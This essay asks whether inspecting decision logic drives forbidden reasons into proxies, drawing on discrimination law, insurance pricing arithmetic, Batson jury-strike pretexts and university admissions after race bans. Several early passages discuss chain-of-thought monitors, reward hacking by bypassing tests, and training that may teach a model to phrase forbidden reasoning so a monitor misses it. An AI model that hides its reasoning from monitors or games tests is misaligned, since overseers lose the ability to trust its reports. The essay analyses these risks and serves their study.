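# Does making decision logic inspectable push disallowed reasoning into proxies?

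## What counts as a proxy, and what inspection could change

Laws against discrimination forbid certain reasons for a decision. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from refusing to hire someone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. European Union law bars insurers from pricing a policy by sex. Developers of language models set similar rules. For example, a model asked to repair a program should repair it rather than get round the tests that check the repair. People enforce these rules partly by inspecting how decisions are made, as when a regulator reads a pricing formula or an engineer reads the text a model wrote while working out an answer.

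A rule against using a particular reason, or the inspection that goes with it, may shift that reason into a proxy instead of removing it. Race correlates with postcode and sex with occupation, so if a lender deletes race from its model, postcode may get more weight than before. How often this happens is a separate question from whether inspection contributes to it, though writers on the subject often conflate the two.

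### Terms from discrimination law

Decision logic is the set of factors a decision-maker or model uses and the weight it gives each. A disallowed factor is one that a rule forbids as a basis for a decision. In discrimination law, these are protected traits, which are personal characteristics such as race or sex. A proxy is a permitted factor that influences a decision because it carries information about a disallowed one. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the usual example. A bank trains a system on twenty years of loan records to predict who will have trouble repaying. The records don't include skin colour, but the system bases its predictions on postcode, which closely tracks skin colour in a segregated city.

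The word "because" matters in that definition because most things about a person correlate at least a little with race or sex, so correlation alone would make almost any factor a proxy. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin gene. The result correlates with race, but someone who uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia is hardly using it as a stand-in for race. Tschantz distinguishes proxy capacity, meaning how accurately a factor could recreate the trait, from proxy use, meaning whether the factor helps to produce the decision. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, base their legal analysis on the same distinction. They point out that a photograph of a face has ample capacity to reveal skin colour, but a system that processes faces does not necessarily use that capacity against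 anyone.

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, openly or through a proxy chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one group more than another without adequate justification. The European counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination. A firm can often defend a disparate impact by showing a business need for the rule, but disparate treatment is much harder to defend.

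A blind model does not receive the protected trait as an input when it decides. Weerts and colleagues report that most scholars of US law think blindness is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone chose the other inputs to disadvantage a group. (European law does not require intent, and the EU's Court of Justice has treated a decision based on pregnancy as a decision based on sex.) American firms therefore have a strong legal reason to delete the trait and a weaker one to examine what the model does without it. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes a test for detecting proxies and notes that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as the trait.

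Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used a screening platform from the software company Workday, and every application failed. A federal court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, but his disparate impact claims were still pending when Swisher discussed the case. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* uses it as an example of how badly a legal doctrine built on intent fits a statistical procedure, which has no intent.

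### A ban, an inspection and a penalty

A ban is a rule against using a factor. Inspection is someone's ability to see the decision logic, or some evidence of it. A penalty is an adverse consequence of what the inspection finds, such as a lost lawsuit or a lower score for a model in training. Each can exist without the others. An insurer may delete sex from its formula because the law requires it, even if no outsider ever reads the formula. An engineer may read thousands of a model's reasoning traces out of curiosity and change nothing as a result. The motive for disguise comes mainly from the prospect of a penalty. When a ban, a duty to disclose and a fine all take effect in the same year, timing alone cannot show which of them changed the weights.

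Inspectors may see the decision logic itself, such as the weights in a pricing formula, or only an account of it, such as a manager's explanation for turning down a candidate. An account can be wrong or dishonest. It may be a pretext, which is an acceptable reason given in place of the real one. Someone who hands over the actual formula can't disguise what the weights are, but can still give a pretext for why they are there.

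Language models produce something closer to an account, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, which is the text they write while working towards an answer. A monitor is a person or model that reads another model's reasoning or actions to detect misconduct. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading traces can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the evidence it can read. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) quantifies part of this for a given property of the model's answer, such as whether its code bypasses the tests. The measure is how much more accurately the best possible monitor with the trace can identify that property than the best possible monitor with only the prompt.

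A trace can be useful to a monitor without being a full record of how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning. According to the paper, monitoring works only if the incriminating reasoning appears in readable form whenever a harmful action *requires* reasoning. This condition doesn't cover decisions that a model can make without writing out any steps, such as ranking one job applicant above another. An unverbalised factor, one that changes the model's decision but that its trace does not cite as a reason, may then determine the ranking.

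Two more terms apply to models in training. Reward hacking is scoring well on a training task without doing what the task was meant to require. Obfuscation is reasoning that looks acceptable to a monitor while the disallowed behaviour continues. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitorability may be fragile under different training procedures, which is the worry about proxies applied to models.

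Even with full access to the decision logic, an inspector can miss a proxy by only searching an explanation for mentions of the protected trait. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) describes decisions whose explanations never mention the trait but, among the real people in the data, apply only to men.

### Refitting: a proxy that nobody chose

Proxies replace disallowed factors in three ways. The simplest requires no intent. An analyst deletes the disallowed factor's column and refits the model, and the weights on the remaining columns change.

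Suppose an outcome y depends on a permitted factor x and a disallowed factor z:

y = a + bx + cz

The analyst drops z. To see what happens to x, split z into the part that x predicts and a remainder, z = k + dx + u. Here d is the slope of z on x, which is their covariance divided by the variance of x, and u has no correlation with x. Substituting gives

y = (a + ck) + (b + cd)x + cu

The usual fitting method, least squares, treats cu as noise, so the fitted weight on x is b + cd instead of b. Statisticians call the extra term cd omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if z has no effect on the outcome (c = 0) or no correlation with x (d = 0). Žliobaitė (2017) observes in *Fairness-aware machine learning* that collecting more data does not shrink it. If the model has several permitted factors, d is the slope of z on x with the others held fixed. Because b and cd can have opposite signs, the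 weight on a correlate can also fall.

Suppose men cost an insurer 600 a year and women 400, and occupation makes no difference once sex is known. Half its customers are builders, 90% of them men, and half are nurses, 10% of them men. With sex in the formula, each customer pays exactly what customers of that sex cost. Without it, the best the insurer can do is charge each occupation its average cost, which is 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 400 = 580 for builders and 420 for nurses.

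| Customer | Share of customers | Price with sex | Price without sex | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male builder | 45% | 600 | 580 | −20 |
| Female builder | 5% | 400 | 580 | +180 |
| Male nurse | 5% | 600 | 420 | −180 |
| Female nurse | 45% | 400 | 420 | +20 |

The formula gives the same answer. Being male adds 200 to the cost (c), being a builder raises the chance of being male by 0.8 (d), and the weight on being a builder goes from 0 to 200 × 0.8 = 160. The average man now pays 564 and the average woman 436. The ban therefore reduced the gap between them from 200 to 128, but the proxy preserved 64% of it. Female builders, an unusual group, had the largest increase. They each pay 180 more than before, under a rule that bars the insurer from counting their sex.

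When the permitted factors have no effect of their own, the share of the gap that remains equals the share of the variation in the trait that those factors can predict. Here the correlation is 0.8, so 0.8 squared, or 64%, of the gap remains. A correlation of 0.5 would have left 25%, and one of 0.95 about 90%. Banning one column therefore removes less of the gap when the insurer has more data that predicts the trait.

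*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives a general form of this result that does not require a linear model. The price without the trait is the full price averaged over the trait's possible values, weighted by how probable each value is given everything else the insurer knows. Fitting the model makes this inference implicitly, so nobody has to compute the probabilities. The paper's remedy is to weight by the overall shares of men and women instead, which would charge everyone in the example 500. But to work out the full price, the insurer first has to know the sex of at least some of its customers.

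In an invented example from Žliobaitė, the permitted factor, education, has its own effect on salary. Salaries start at 1,000, rise by 100 for each year of education, and are 500 lower for immigrants. A model fitted to ten people without the immigrant column starts at 602 and adds 128 for each year of education. Of that 128, 100 is the real effect of education, and the other 28 arises because education acts as a proxy for immigrant status. Žliobaitė concludes that deleting the trait is likely to amplify discrimination. That is true here relative to a model that learns the effect of immigrant status and then replaces it with a constant, but not relative to the original salaries. The average gap between natives and immigrants is 760 in the original salaries, 333 in the model without the immigrant column, and 260 in the corrected model.

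### Rebuilding and substitution

With occupation as its only input, the insurer's model could recover at most 64% of the gap. A stronger proxy can emerge when an optimiser is able to search for one and is rewarded for finding it. In a toy example from Tschantz, the forbidden trait equals the product of two harmless numbers. A method limited to weighted sums would struggle to express the product, while a more flexible one can construct it and so recover the trait exactly, from two inputs that would each look harmless in a list. Banning the inputs one at a time may not help, because further search can find other combinations that do nearly as well. The clearest case is a system whose target itself depends on the trait, such as software that has to reproduce the insurer's old prices for men and women from shopping records.

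Rebuilding is not sharply distinct from refitting, because information about z that helps predict y improves any model fitted for accuracy. They differ in how much searching is involved and in whether the resulting factor has any use apart from recovering z. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, expect the problem to grow as AI systems become more capable and the data larger, and the arithmetic above supports them.

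Substitution, the remaining route, requires a decision-maker who knows what the inspector will read. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes "masking", in which a company that wants to reject applicants of a certain ethnicity rejects certain postal codes instead. Masking changes the weights used in the decision, whereas a pretext changes only the stated reason. With a pretext, the decisions would be the same before and after, but the forbidden reason would be gone from the explanations. *Protected Grounds* states that accidental proxy discrimination is probably more common than the deliberate kind. That seems right for models, though victims of either may never learn of it and nobody has a good count.

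Of the three routes, only substitution depends on someone inspecting the logic; refitting and rebuilding happen either way. But training can produce an effect similar to substitution without the model knowing or planning anything. If a model's score drops whenever a monitor finds forbidden text in its trace, training favours whatever text gets past the monitor. That includes text reflecting honest conduct, but it may also include forbidden reasoning in wording the monitor misses.

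### Why the law finds proxies hard to classify

None of this settles which proxies are legally or morally objectionable. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) sorts the existing answers into three groups and finds that each fits some cases but not others.

On Prince and Schwarcz's statistical account, a variable is a proxy for a forbidden trait if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with that trait. Suppose the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, but its algorithm uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it correlates with the genes, so it would predict nothing after controlling for them. Membership therefore looks like a proxy, as does occupation in the insurance example. Hellman objects with the case of a bank that lends by postcode. Postcode also tracks wealth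 and income, so it would still predict repayment after controlling for race. On this account, then, postcode is not a proxy for race, which many people find hard to accept.

That objection depends on reading "only" strictly. In a passage that Tschantz quotes, Prince and Schwarcz require only that a factor's usefulness derive "at least in part" from its link with the trait. On this looser reading, a factor can be partly a proxy, and the term cd measures how much. In Žliobaitė's model, cd is 28 of the 128 added to pay for each year of education.

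On historical accounts, such as the one the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson defends, whether something is a proxy depends on how the connection arose. Postcode is a proxy for race on these accounts because past discrimination explains who lives where. The Facebook group is not a proxy, since patients would seek each other's company even in a society with no history of injustice towards them. The intentional account appears in US constitutional law. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had acted "because of" the harm to women and not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, neither the Facebook group nor the postcode is a proxy.

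Hellman doubts that anything could show which of these descriptions is correct, because people use the word "proxy" in all three ways. The important question is the normative one of when a decision based on a proxy should face the same burden of justification as a decision based on the trait. The answer depends on what discrimination is, which people disagree about. Suppose Jack sincerely thinks race is irrelevant but hires Jane over Jamal because an unconscious bias makes Jamal's record look weaker to him. Jack has discriminated by race if discrimination depends on what caused his decision, but not if it depends on the reasons he acted on. On the reasons view, a machine-learning system almost never uses a proxy, so refitting and rebuilding do not count as proxy use, and deliberate masking is nearly the only route that does. On the causes view, all three routes can count.

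Deciding what counts as a proxy also requires a view of why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman argues that treating people differently by race or sex tends to demean them, so a proxy deserves the same suspicion when using it expresses something similar. An algorithm that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, clearly fails that test. Lending by postcode is a closer case. A university that favours applicants whose parents did not go to college, in order to admit more Black and Latino students, passes, even though it chose the criterion for its link with race. A memorandum that US Attorney General Pam Bondi issued in July 2025 instead states that neutral criteria that function as proxies break federal law if anyone designs or applies them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected trait. The two views would lead to different verdicts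 on the university even if the data were identical.

### Three questions for every case

Whether weight moved onto a correlate is a factual question, so we can investigate it without first deciding which of these theories is right. To do so, we ask the same three questions about every case.

Reliance on a disallowed factor can be understood narrowly, as direct use of the factor, or broadly, as including the gap that remains between groups. In the insurance example, direct reliance on sex fell from 200 to zero, but the gap between men and women fell only to 128. When only a decision-maker's statements are available, fewer mentions of the factor are weak evidence that reliance fell until something else, usually the decisions themselves, confirms it.

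Tschantz describes the natural test of whether removing a trait from a model increases the weight on its correlates. The auditor fits the model with and without the trait and compares the weight on the suspected proxy. This requires data on the trait, which institutions blind to it often lack. The test can also mislead. If two factors carry the same information, ridge regression, a common fitting method, gives each a weight of 0.5 when both are present and gives either one a weight of 1 when it is alone, so each will look like a proxy for the other. Deciding which is the proxy requires knowledge of the subject.

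Showing that inspection caused the change requires a comparison that keeps the ban fixed and varies the inspection, or at least evidence that the decision-maker or the training process was responding to what the inspector would see. In the insurance example, inspection did not cause the change, because the weight on being a builder goes to 160 whether the insurer publishes its formula or keeps it secret.

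## Lawyers who must give race-neutral reasons for striking jurors

In an American jury trial, each side can usually remove a limited number of prospective jurors without giving a reason, through what are called peremptory strikes. Challenges for cause are unlimited, but the lawyer must convince the judge that the juror is biased. Since 1986, a prosecutor who appears to be using peremptory strikes to remove jurors by race has had to give a race-neutral reason, and the judge has had to decide whether to believe it. This requirement is the nearest human equivalent of having a monitor read a model's reasoning trace.

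The ban on race-based strikes is older than lawyers' duty to explain their strikes. *Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Race-Based Peremptory Challenges* (Kennard, 2011) traces the history. In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted that striking Black jurors because of their race violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but a defendant had to prove that the prosecutor did this systematically, over many trials. A federal appeals court later remarked that this could mean searching old dockets for the race of past defendants and how each side had used its strikes. In 1986 the Court let defendants rely on the strikes in their own trial. The ban stayed much the same while inspection became far easier to trigger, so comparing strikes from before and after 1986 could help show whether inspection pushes lawyers toward proxies.

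### The three steps

An all-white jury convicted James Batson, a Black man, after the prosecutor struck all four Black people on the panel. In *Batson v. Kentucky*, the U.S. Supreme Court set up a three-step procedure for challenging such strikes. First, the defendant points to facts that suggest a strike was based on race. Second, the prosecutor gives a race-neutral reason. Third, the judge decides whether the strike was discriminatory. At the second step, a prosecutor cannot simply claim to have acted in good faith, or say that a Black juror would favour a Black defendant. Later rulings extended the procedure to defence lawyers and to strikes based on sex.

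The second step requires very little. A Missouri prosecutor explained that he had struck a Black man for his long, unkempt hair, his moustache and his beard. A federal appeals court found this explanation inadequate because it had nothing to do with the man's ability to serve. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), holding that the second step "does not demand an explanation that is persuasive, or even plausible". Any reason is enough at that stage if it is not itself discriminatory. The Court reasoned that the person who objects to a strike has to prove discrimination, and that ending the inquiry because a reason is silly would shift that burden to the prosecutor. The judge can still disbelieve the reason at the third step, and the Court expected that judges would probably find "implausible or fantastic" reasons to be pretexts.

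In dissent, Justice Stevens asked why "the juror had a beard" should be an acceptable answer when "I had a hunch" is not, and he quoted a Missouri judgment warning that prosecutors could easily adopt rote neutral explanations. The majority's logic holds up, but it relies almost entirely on the third step to catch discriminatory strikes, and trial judges do not always carry out that step.

Denning (2026), in *Case Summary*, describes the Mississippi trial of Terry Pitchford, a Black man who faced the death penalty. The prosecutor struck four of the five Black prospective jurors. The prosecutor said that one had returned to court fifteen minutes late, that two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and that the fourth was, like Pitchford, young, unmarried and a father. The judge declared each reason race-neutral without hearing the defence's reply or deciding whether the reasons were genuine.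 In a county that was 40% Black, a jury of eleven white people and one Black person convicted Pitchford and sentenced him to death.

In *Pitchford v. Cain*, decided on 28 May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the trial judge had skipped the third step and that Mississippi's highest court had been unreasonable to say Pitchford had waived his objection. The four dissenters thought he had not met the strict standard that federal law sets for overturning a state court's decision. The Court sent the case back to the federal appeals court. It did not decide whether the prosecutor had discriminated, as Mississippi Public Broadcasting noted in *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi death row inmate in jury discrimination case*.

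When judges do carry out the third step, their best test of a stated reason is to compare it with other evidence. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), prosecutors had struck ten of eleven Black prospective jurors, and the Supreme Court found that some of their reasons applied equally to white jurors they had kept. In *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008), a prosecutor said that a Black student teacher would miss too much work, although a dean at his university had said the absence would not be a problem. In both cases the reasons sounded acceptable on their own, and the Court rejected them only after making such comparisons.

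### Mock strikes

Real trials rarely allow a clean test, because no two jurors differ only in race. Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, therefore ran an experiment with college students, law students and practising lawyers. Each participant played a prosecutor with one strike left in the robbery and assault trial of a Black defendant, where the prosecution's case relied heavily on DNA evidence. They had to strike one of two men, either a journalist who had written about police misconduct or an advertising executive who distrusted statistics. The researchers designed the two profiles to be about equally unattractive to a prosecutor. Half the participants saw a Black journalist and a white executive, and the other half saw the races reversed.

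Morrison, in *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, reports the results:

| Prospective juror | Struck when Black | Struck when white |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist who wrote about police misconduct | 77% | 53% |
| Executive sceptical of statistics | 47% | 23% |

The 24-point gaps in the two rows are a single finding, because everyone who spared the journalist had to strike the executive. The gap implies that race changed the choice of at least 24% of participants. Yet 96% gave either the journalist's familiarity with police misconduct or the executive's scepticism about statistics as their most important reason, so at most 4% could have put race first.

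*On Race, Judgment, and Ideology* (Sommers, 2007) recounts that when the journalist was Black, participants said they were mainly worried about his familiarity with police corruption. When the executive was Black, they said attitudes to science were more important. The stated reasons still had some basis. Averaged over both versions, participants struck the journalist 65% of the time and the executive 35%, so the profiles mattered at least as much as race did. A judge would find these explanations hard to reject because they are partly true. Language models that give neutral reasons for biased decisions about job applicants create the same difficulty.

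Earlier experiments had found this reweighting in hiring and college admissions. Across six studies in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004), people inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. This let them favour candidates by race or gender while appearing unbiased to others and to themselves. Sommers likewise thinks that many people who deny using race believe their own denials. If so, a judge who looks for signs of lying will miss many biased strikes.

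None of this shows that inspection causes people to disguise their reasons. Sommers and Norton's participants avoided mentioning race even though they faced no judge or penalty and the experimenters had not told them about *Batson*. To measure the effect of a prohibition, researchers have to remind some participants of the rule and not others, and the studies that did so had conflicting results.

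*Bias in jury selection* (Norton, Sommers and Brauner, 2007) tested whether people strike jurors based on sex, using the case of a woman accused of murdering her abusive husband. Participants playing the prosecutor struck women more often than men and justified it with other facts about the juror, such as that she was a parent or a counsellor. Explicit instructions not to use gender didn't remove the bias and led participants to give more elaborate justifications. This is the best laboratory evidence that prohibiting a reason can change how people explain a decision without removing the bias from it.

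Kennard found something different with 171 working prosecutors, who had questioned an average of about 42 jury panels each. They read versions of the same two juror profiles, and some also read a warning about *Batson*. Race had less effect on the choices of those who read the warning. However, the bias was against the white juror, the opposite of what Kennard had predicted. In an undergraduate thesis with 336 participants, *The Influence of Racial Bias on Jury Selection*, Abramowitz found a slight bias against Black jurors, which disappeared when participants were told not to use race.

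So a warning sometimes does reduce reliance on the forbidden factor. Warnings may correct a bias people have not noticed in themselves but do little against a deliberate strategy. In the murder case, participants may have thought that women would sympathise with the defendant and struck them on purpose. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their participants and in the trait they tested.

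### Strikes in real trials

Lawyers in court have stronger motives than experimental participants, because they want to win and would lose the strike if they admitted to a racial motive. Morrison quotes a trial lawyer who said that "pretext is the name of the game here".

Kennard summarises a study by Gabbidon and colleagues of 184 *Batson* disputes that reached the federal appeals courts between 2002 and 2006. Lawyers gave race-neutral reasons in more than 75% of the cases, and the courts accepted 79% of those. Acceptable reasons included a juror's body language, limited life experience, or a criminal record in the family. The study covered only appealed disputes, so the figures may not describe ordinary trials.

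Large racial gaps in jury strikes persisted under *Batson*. Grosso and O'Brien (2012) examined the trials of everyone on North Carolina's death row in July 2010, which spanned twenty years, and found that prosecutors had struck eligible Black jurors at about 2.5 times the rate of others. A study of 390 felony trials in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, between 1994 and 2002 found a ratio above three. The gap can be larger for individual prosecutors. Doug Evans, who prosecuted Pitchford, also tried a Black man named Curtis Flowers six times for the same offence. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row*, Evans struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors he could have struck. The Supreme Court overturned Flowers's conviction in 2019. Striking nearly every eligible Black juror is far better evidence of a racial motive than any reason Evans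 could have given for striking one of them.

A gap in strike rates does not prove that race itself caused the strikes. Surveys that Kennard cites have found Black Americans less trusting of the police and less supportive of the death penalty than white Americans. A prosecutor who struck everyone with those views would remove Black jurors at a higher rate, even without knowing anyone's race. It is disputed whether the law should allow this. In a concurring opinion at the Connecticut Court of Appeals (2017), a judge wrote that *Batson* was never meant to let lawyers strike members of a minority solely for holding beliefs common in that minority. On that view, distrust of the police is an objectionable proxy even when it is the prosecutor's real reason for the strike.

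At least one study, by David Baldus and colleagues, compares strikes before and after *Batson* (1986), using 317 capital murder trials held in Philadelphia between 1981 and 1997. According to the figures Justice Breyer cited in his *Miller-El* concurrence, prosecutors struck 51% of Black jurors and 26% of others, while defence lawyers struck 26% of Black jurors and 54% of others. Race-based strikes by prosecutors declined by only 2% after *Batson*. In a passage Morrison quotes, Baldus concluded that the Supreme Court had "completely misunderstood" how firmly lawyers on both sides believed such strikes were necessary to protect their clients.

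This evidence comes from one city and one kind of trial, and other things changed over those years. Taken at face value, it suggests that the duty to give reasons changed what lawyers said much more than whom they struck, which would make the neutral reasons mostly pretexts. Strike rates by race alone can't show whether lawyers had begun to use those reasons as proxies for race. To show that, a study would have to find that, among jurors of the same race, a factor such as distrust of the police predicted strikes more strongly after 1986 than before.

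### Banned reasons, no strikes, and criteria fixed in advance

Washington State's Supreme Court adopted General Rule 37 in 2018 to address the weakness of the third step. Under the rule, a judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer who knows that unconscious bias has kept people off juries could view race or ethnicity as a factor, even without finding that the lawyer meant to discriminate. The rule also presumes certain reasons invalid, including distrust of the police, a close relationship with someone who has been convicted of a crime, living in a high-crime neighbourhood, and having a child outside marriage. A lawyer who cites a juror's demeanour as a reason needs the judge or the other side to corroborate the behaviour.

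That list would probably have covered the reasons given for three of the four strikes in Pitchford's trial. Only the reason for striking the juror who came back late is clearly outside it. California's section 231.7, which has applied to criminal trials since 2022, contains a similar test and a longer list. A lawyer there can rely on a listed reason only by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it is unrelated to bias against a group and bears on the juror's ability to be fair.

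These rules have changed the outcome of appeals. In *State v. Tesfasilasye* (2022), Washington's Supreme Court overturned a conviction because an objective observer could have seen race as a factor in two strikes, and it did not need to find that the prosecutor had intended to discriminate. An overturned conviction does not show whether lawyers now strike fewer minority jurors. Testing that would mean comparing strike rates from before and after 2018 with those of a state that kept the older test. A list alone would encourage lawyers to find unlisted reasons, so the objective-observer test, which covers every reason, is probably the more important half of the reform.

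Arizona went further and abolished peremptory strikes from January 2022. Justice Marshall had recommended this in 1986, writing that nothing less would end discrimination in jury selection. The American Society of Trial Consultants opposes abolition, though its members work on jury selection and so have an interest in the matter. In the *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges*, it calls the arguments for such changes unsubstantiated and prefers other remedies for bias.

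Abolishing peremptory strikes ends their use to remove jurors by race. If the old motives persist, they should appear in challenges for cause, for example if prosecutors ask judges to remove more Black jurors who say they distrust the police. But convincing a judge that a juror is biased is harder than giving a neutral-sounding excuse. Abolition may also change who sits on juries less than the figures for prosecutors suggest. In thirteen North Carolina felony trials that Kennard describes, prosecutors made 71% of the strikes against Black jurors and defence lawyers made 81% of those against white jurors. These roughly cancelled out, so Black and white jurors were removed at about the same rate overall.

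The remaining approach tries to prevent reweighting. In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man and a woman, one streetwise and the other well educated, for a job such as police chief. Participants judged each applicant's strengths accurately but decided that the job required whatever strengths the applicant of the preferred sex had. The discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicants' sex. *Batson*, by contrast, lets lawyers choose their reasons after they have seen the juror.

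It is less clear that this would work for juries. Modjadidi (2018), in *Testing the Efficacy of Interventions to Decrease Racial Bias in Jury Selection*, tested methods from hiring research in a mock jury selection. Only the jurors' attitudes predicted whom participants struck, so there was no racial bias for the methods to reduce. Prosecutors could in principle write down what they object to before seeing the panel, and a judge could hold them to it. But a prosecutor who commits in advance to striking everyone who distrusts the police, and does so consistently, will still remove more Black jurors than white ones.

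## University admissions after bans on considering race

Affirmative action in American university admissions gave an advantage to applicants from under-represented racial groups. In 1996 California's voters banned it at the state's public universities through Proposition 209, and a federal appeals court ended it in Texas in *Hopwood v. Texas*. These universities could no longer consider an applicant's race, but they could still openly seek a racially mixed class by changing how much everything else in an application counted. A prosecutor who strikes jurors by race, by contrast, has to conceal both the aim and the method.

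### Preferences that do not use race

In *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality* (1999, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2003), Chan and Eyster model a college that ranks applicants on a single measure of ability. If the college may consider race, it takes the best-qualified candidates from each group. Under a ban, it can favour the lower-scoring group only by making admission depend less on ability, so it chooses partly at random. In their model, a ban always reduces diversity and may also lower the average quality of the class.

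Real applications contain more than one number. Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, point out that a college can therefore favour traits that are more common in the group it wants to admit. Let x stand for an applicant's traits, β for the weight each trait deserves as a predictor of performance at college, and γ for the weight it deserves as a predictor of belonging to the minority group. A college with no interest in diversity admits everyone whose predicted performance, β·x, exceeds a threshold. If it wants more minority students and may consider race, it keeps the weights β and sets a lower threshold for minority applicants. If it may not consider race, its best policy is to admit everyone for whom

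(β + θγ)·x > μ

where μ is the threshold and θ is just large enough to reach the target. This has the same form as the omitted-variable formula, b + cd, except that the college chooses θ on purpose.

Suppose a college has 100 places and 200 applicants, of whom 40 belong to a minority group, and it wants 20 minority students.

| Predicted grade | Parents went to college | Applicants | Minority applicants | Admitted with no preference | Admitted with race visible | Admitted with race hidden |
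|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Yes | 80 | 8 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 80 | Yes | 20 | 2 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 70 | No | 20 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | Yes | 80 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no preference, the class has an average predicted grade of 88 and includes 10 minority students. If the college can see race, it can replace ten majority applicants predicted to get 80 with ten minority applicants predicted to get 70. The class then has 20 minority students, and the average falls to 87. If the college can't see race, it can add 15 points for applicants whose parents did not go to college, which lifts everyone in the third row to 85, above everyone in the second. The class also has 20 minority students, but the average falls to 86. The average falls twice as far because the bonus matches race imperfectly. Eight majority applicants predicted to get 70 displace majority applicants predicted to get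 80, and the two minority applicants predicted to get 80 lose their places.

To estimate the loss in academic performance at real institutions, Fryer and colleagues took the students who entered seven selective colleges in 1989 and simulated each college halving its class while keeping the same share of Black students. They set the average predicted class rank under no preference at 100. Classes scored 98.7 when the colleges could consider race and 96.2 when they could not. For comparison, a college that had no diversity goal but ignored SAT scores, the main standardised admissions test, would score 96.9.

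The blind formula can produce strange weights. At one of the research universities, θ is about 68. An extra 100 points on the SAT maths test raised a student's predicted class rank by 6.33 percentile points but lowered the predicted probability of being Black by 0.10. The weight on maths is therefore 6.33 − 68 × 0.10, or about −0.5, so the college would do best to count a good maths score slightly against an applicant. Living in a neighbourhood with many Black residents, which predicted a lower class rank, would become a large advantage. These estimates come from enrolled students, not all applicants, and Fryer and colleagues admit that they have no good remedy for the bias this may cause.

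They also expect blind preferences to weaken the incentive to study. Suppose applicants who work hard get in with probability A₁ and others with probability A₀, and that a fraction π₁ of the majority and π₂ of the minority work hard. If the college treats everyone alike, the two groups' admission rates differ by (π₁ − π₂)(A₁ − A₀). A college that insists on equal rates while π₁ and π₂ still differ has to make A₁ equal to A₀, so working hard doesn't improve anyone's chances. A college that can see race can equalize the rates and still reward hard work, because it takes the strongest applicants within each group.

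### How the University of California changed its weights

The University of California (UC) first admitted undergraduates under the ban in 1998. In a chapter of Backes's *Essays on the Impacts of Affirmative Action* (2012), Backes, Kate Antonovics and Valerie Ramey analysed records of every first-year applicant to eight UC campuses from 1995 to 2000, about 286,000 people. For each campus, they estimated how much test scores, school grades, parents' income and education, and minority status (being Black, Hispanic or Native American) affected the chance of admission, and how each effect changed after the ban. Antonovics and Backes published a later version of the study in 2014.

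The estimates for Berkeley, the most selective campus, are in percentage points:

| Effect on the chance of admission to Berkeley | 1995–97 | 1998–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Being a minority applicant | +42 | +11 |
| SAT maths score one standard deviation higher | +10 | +5 |
| SAT verbal score one standard deviation higher | +14 | +10 |
| School grades one standard deviation higher | +14 | +16 |

The changes roughly match what the theory predicts. With the other academic measures held fixed, maths scores differed most between minority applicants and others, and all eight campuses gave those scores less weight. School grades hardly differed between the groups on the same basis, and most campuses, though not UCLA or San Diego, gave grades more weight. Most campuses also gave a larger advantage to applicants whose parents had less money or education.

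Backes estimated how much the new weights helped minority applicants by simulating admissions with race ignored throughout, so that only the other weights changed. At Berkeley, minority applicants' simulated chances rose from 10.7% to 12.1%, while other applicants' fell from 33% to 27.6%, narrowing the gap by 6.8 percentage points. The direct advantage of being a minority applicant fell by 31 points, so reweighting made up for a little over a fifth of the loss. The actual admission rate for minority applicants fell from 52% to 25%. At several of the less selective campuses, the new weights slightly reduced minority applicants' relative chances.

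These figures are uncertain, partly because Berkeley became harder to get into over the same years, which alone can change the estimated weights. The remaining 11-point advantage may mean that admissions officers still considered race, or that minority applicants had strengths the data omit, such as better essays.

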